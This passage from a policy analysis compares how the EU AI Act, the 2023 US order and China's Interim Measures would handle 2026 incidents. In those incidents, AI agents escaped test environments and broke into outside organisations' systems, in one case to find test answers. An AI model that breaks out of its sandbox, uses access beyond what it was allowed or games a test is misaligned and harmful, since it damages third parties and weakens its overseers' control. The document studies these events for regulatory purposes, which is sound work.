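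The same law tightened other rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes two new bans, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't contain these bans. The legislators added them during negotiations, so an elected Parliament helped turn a new concern into binding law in about a year.

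The Omnibus gave frontier developers no extra time as model providers, but they could still learn from it that EU deadlines can be postponed when the technical work behind them is late, even though a statute is harder to change than an executive order. A developer that expects the next deadline to be postponed too has less reason to hire people to meet it.

### Whether faster rules mean less public say

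Speed and public deliberation seem to trade off, because holding hearings and reading comments take time. The CAC left itself little time to weigh comments on the Interim Measures, and Trump issued his June 2026 order without public comment. The AI Act took years and went through several rounds of public debate.

The times in the table only partly support this claim. The AI Omnibus passed through the same Parliament and Council as the AI Act in a fifth of the time. California's elected legislature passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction, and the law applied three months later. China's labelling rules took just as long without a vote, and the slowest item in the table is a Chinese statute. The type of rule explains the time taken at least as well as how much say the public had.

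Circumstances helped the two fast democratic laws pass quickly, however. The Omnibus mostly postponed duties, which is easier to agree on than creating them, and the August deadline added pressure. SB 53 followed a stricter bill that California's governor had vetoed in 2024, so legislators had already spent a year arguing about frontier models. A legislature can probably move much faster on a subject after working through it slowly once.

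Some of the EU's delay also had nothing to do with deliberation. Companies had duties for a year before the AI Office could enforce them, and nobody was debating those duties during that time. The Parliament and the Council could have given the Office its powers in August 2025, 365 days earlier. They would have had to pay for more staff sooner, but they wouldn't have had to cut any hearings.

The usual proposal for avoiding the trade-off is to put broad duties in a statute and technical details in rules that can be changed more quickly. For example, a legislature might require developers to keep the risk of serious cyberattacks low, while officials choose the hacking tests and update them as models improve. The AI Act works roughly like this, and its central duties still suit the technology.

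This division works only if the technical standards are ready when the legal duty starts, and those for high-risk systems weren't. A legislature could guard against delays by writing a simple fallback into the statute, such as requiring developers to hire an independent evaluator and follow a published interim test if the standard is late. The duty would then start on time, and companies that dislike the fallback would have a reason to help finish the standard.

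The AI Act also leaves developers to decide how much risk they may impose on other people, and updating the tests faster won't return that choice to voters. The Parliament and the Council could set the limit on that risk and review it perhaps every two years, while the AI Office publishes each new test for a short comment period. A 30-day period would still fit easily between the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

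## A worked case from 2026: AI agents that broke into outside organisations during tests

On 21 July 2026, twelve days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked another company during a test. Anthropic and Google later disclosed that their models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests, and Meta reported a similar lapse. These incidents are a hard case for any rule on frontier models, because the models harmed outsiders while the developers were still testing them in-house or through a contractor.

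### How the incidents came to light

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then identified the agent as its own. The agent ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test.

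Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which the company's models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

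The three Anthropic models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about newer models from three incidents.

Irregular was also running the tests in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that human error had given a fictional target the same name as a real internet domain. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information.

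The fourth case is the least clear. RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download software packages, had to suspend new accounts for four days from 12 May and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Three independent researchers traced the attack to OpenAI 122 days later. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they had only carried out "harmless tasks" and gathered public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had also tried to exploit security flaws.

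| Incident | When | How the affected organisations found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic began contacting them on 27 July | Anthropic's post of 30 July |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | RubyGems saw the attack at once, but not who was behind it | The researchers' report of 11 September |
| Google, three companies | May | Google says it made sure they knew | A *Wall Street Journal* report, which Google confirmed on 18 September |
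| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Its own security team detected the intrusion | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's on 21 July |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. An inspector would probably have missed them too, because only about one run in 23,500 was affected. An inspector who read 1,000 records chosen at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing an incident. Anthropic could search all the records and found the three incidents within two days. A regulator therefore depends heavily on the developer to look for incidents and report what it finds.

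OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, and OpenAI did not disclose it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations: OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. The first would be a failure of monitoring and the second a failure of honesty, and outsiders still can't tell which it was.

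Anthropic and Google both said their incidents were closer to test setup mistakes than to model misalignment. This may well be right, but it is a weak defence, because officials can judge whether a company checked an internet connection far more easily than they can judge why a model behaved as it did.

### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, but on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that the company had not reported the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson said the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also had not reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

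It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A four-day freeze on new accounts at a software registry doesn't clearly qualify. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, goes further and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it lets the company decide what counts as serious. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the reporting duty fairly narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

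This is a serious gap, because a regulator needs to hear about near misses as well as disasters. The RubyGems attack came two months before the one on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had investigated and reported it in May, officials could have asked about the company's control over its agents while there was still time to improve that control before the second attack.

The public learned about OpenAI's missing report from a journalist's question, and about the attack from independent researchers. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The framework could help, but OpenAI still decides which cases it covers.

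### What the AI Office asked

Senior Commission officials responded on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked some of the most advanced developers about security and more than 30 companies about copyright.

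The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

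The requests were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, publicly described the topics but wouldn't name the recipients. Europeans could see that enforcement had begun, but not whether the developers in the news were being questioned.

In October, press reports named OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 24 November, Uuk described further questions that the Commission had put to the two companies, possibly as part of the same exchange. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked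 about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The public therefore knows that both companies replied, but not what they said. Almost everything the public knows about the attacks comes from the developers, the affected organisations, journalists and the RubyGems researchers.

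### How the AI Act performed

The Act did best on durability. Its duties for new models had applied since August 2025, so the same law was in force when the incidents happened, when they became public and when officials started asking questions.

The Act's coverage is less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic sell GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, so the AI Office can at least question them as providers of those models. Its power over the two research prototypes is less clear, because there is a dispute over whether the Act covers models that never go on the market. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk even if they happened during internal research. The Act also places no direct duty on Irregular, although errors in Irregular's test environments affected two developers. The Code encourages developers to use independent evaluators, so they will probably use more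 outside test environments.

By 6 December the Commission had imposed no sanction. The companies had taken the main steps themselves. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow its research. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. These were sensible decisions, but either company could reverse them without anyone else's permission.

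Elected politicians have put some pressure on the Commission, and in November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on AI incidents. The organisations that the models attacked have less influence. Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, can send the Office information, for example, but cannot require it to make a decision.

The Commission sent its first formal requests 34 days after OpenAI's announcement. That was quick by its standards, especially as it had no enforcement powers for the first twelve of those days. But 138 days after the announcement, it hadn't opened a formal investigation, and OpenAI had since released GPT-6 Astra.

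### What the 2023 order would have required

If the research prototypes were trained using more than 10^26 operations, Biden's order would have covered them more clearly than the AI Act does, because the order's duties began with training rather than sale.

OpenAI would also have had to report the results of the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, because the order covered tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. Getting out of a closed environment and into another company's servers clearly demonstrates that ability. The same duty would have covered Anthropic's and Google's tests, again if the models were large enough.

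The order's reporting requirement probably would not have covered the RubyGems incident. OpenAI says those agents were doing ordinary tasks rather than taking part in a hacking test, and the order contained no general duty to report incidents. It also set no deadline for telling the victims. Under the quarterly schedule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the department might not have heard about a July incident until October.

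Officials could then have done little about the attack, and the public wouldn't have seen the report. If OpenAI had followed the order but published nothing, Americans might have heard about the attack only from Hugging Face, which at first didn't know whose agent it was.

### What American authorities did instead

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that US officials discussed possible misuse of GPT-5.6 with OpenAI before the model's wide release. The Hugging Face incident became public within days of that release. The talks concerned misuse by customers, but the attack came from inside OpenAI.

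The federal response consisted mostly of promises from companies and requests for information. In the September Accord, six companies promised to make sure their models don't break into other systems, and a month later the government's task force told them to report incidents. The Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from OpenAI, which said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike the Accord, these demands have legal force, but the commission has to apply a law about the treatment of consumers to an attack on another company's servers.

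Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that some members of Congress proposed requiring developers to build in a "kill switch", a way to suspend a model that poses a severe risk. This might have shortened the attack on Hugging Face once someone noticed it, but it would not have helped the organisations in Anthropic's case, because nobody knew that a model needed to be suspended.

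California's SB 53 looks like the most relevant law because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could plausibly argue that none of the 2026 incidents met these conditions.

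The public may also never learn whether California is investigating them. A watchdog group earlier accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, and Fortune (2026) reports that state officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lawsuits by Florida and eight other states are more open because a company has to answer in court.

### What the Interim Measures would require

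The 2026 disclosures described here came from American companies, so this part is an inference, based on the text of the Chinese rules, about how they would apply if a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into a software registry during a test.

The Interim Measures would probably require nothing of the developer, which would not have to report the incident, tell the registry or stop the test. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and a model in testing falls under that exemption. If the developer later put the model into a chatbot, the filing would not include a test of the model's ability to hack.

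The result would change only slightly if the model already powered a public chatbot, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The measures would then apply to the chatbot, and regulators could inspect the service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. The duty to stop illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities would still fit poorly, because it concerns what a service produces for its users, and this attack would have happened in a test that no user saw.

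Other Chinese laws would matter more. The Cybersecurity Law forbids breaking into other people's networks, and separate CAC rules require network operators to report serious security incidents within hours. The reporting rules would apply to a Chinese registry that the model attacked, and to the developer if its own systems were compromised, as OpenAI's were. They would do little to help a registry in another country.

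In practice, the CAC could summon the developer without a precise legal basis, because the developer will want approval for its next chatbot. The CAC could probably get answers faster than the AI Office did. But the Interim Measures wouldn't require it to publish them, and Chinese journalists and researchers would have much less freedom to expose the incident.

### Whether requests for information are enough

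The Commission maintains that Europe needs no new powers. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the powers exist, but he told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office the political backing, money and expertise to act at once.

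Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, calls the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. He reports that the November open letter to EU leaders also calls for tougher enforcement and for independent checks on developers' claims, for example about computing use and test results. Its signatories include the two members of the Parliament, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories also support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

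Both sides think the Act contains the necessary powers, but they disagree about how soon to use them. It makes sense to start with questions, because a company can challenge a fine in court, and the Commission would probably lose if it couldn't establish what had happened. The AI Office also has limited staff. At the end of July it had 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and the Commission's request for 38 more depends on the 2027 budget, according to Soares.

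But the RubyGems attack supports the campaigners' demand for independent checks. Officials who relied on OpenAI's answers would have missed the attack, which three outsiders pieced together from public evidence. OpenAI either didn't know what its agents had done, and so couldn't have told the AI Office, or knew and had already chosen not to tell the victim.

An ordinary evaluation of the model wouldn't have been enough either, because it could show how well the model hacks but not whether the developer had sealed off its test environment or read the records afterwards. To check that, the Office would need access to the records and to the engineers who ran the tests. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour and publish their findings, and Anthropic began talks with METR about a similar review. The public learns more from such reviews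 than from confidential replies to a regulator, but the company invites the reviewers and agrees the terms with them.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points to another difficulty with the Office's strongest power, which is to restrict a model. A provider can say that it has fixed the problem or now uses a different model. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer solves the safety problem. Cutting off access suits the 2026 incidents better than a recall, because taking GPT-5.6 off the European market wouldn't have made OpenAI's test environment safer.

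The Office could begin with that measure and demand the test records at the same time, before deciding on a fine. SaferAI was one of the organisations that had urged the Commission in July to use its powers early. Its Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years", and four months had passed by December.

### The six questions applied to this case

| Question | AI Act | 2023 order | Interim Measures (inferred) |
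|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule last? | Yes, in force throughout | No, revoked 18 months before the Hugging Face incident | Yes, in force throughout |
| Whom does it cover? | Providers of released models; disputed for the prototypes | Would have covered both above 10^26 operations | Not a model that stays in testing |
| What must developers disclose, and can anyone check it? | Serious incidents; OpenAI reported one of three, and the AI Office has relied on written answers | Results of hacking tests, with no inspections | Nothing about the test |
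| What follows a breach? | No sanction by 6 December; fines of up to 3% of turnover possible | Small penalties for not reporting, none for the attack | Nothing under the measures; other laws might apply |
| Can the public change the rule and question the regulator? | Partly: members of the Parliament can press the Commission, but the companies' replies are secret | Partly: through elections, but the reports would have been secret | Hardly: no competitive elections and no duty to publish |
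| Does it act in time? | First requests after 34 days; no formal investigation after 138 | Early notice of the prototypes, but perhaps months before news of the attack | No step required before a public launch |
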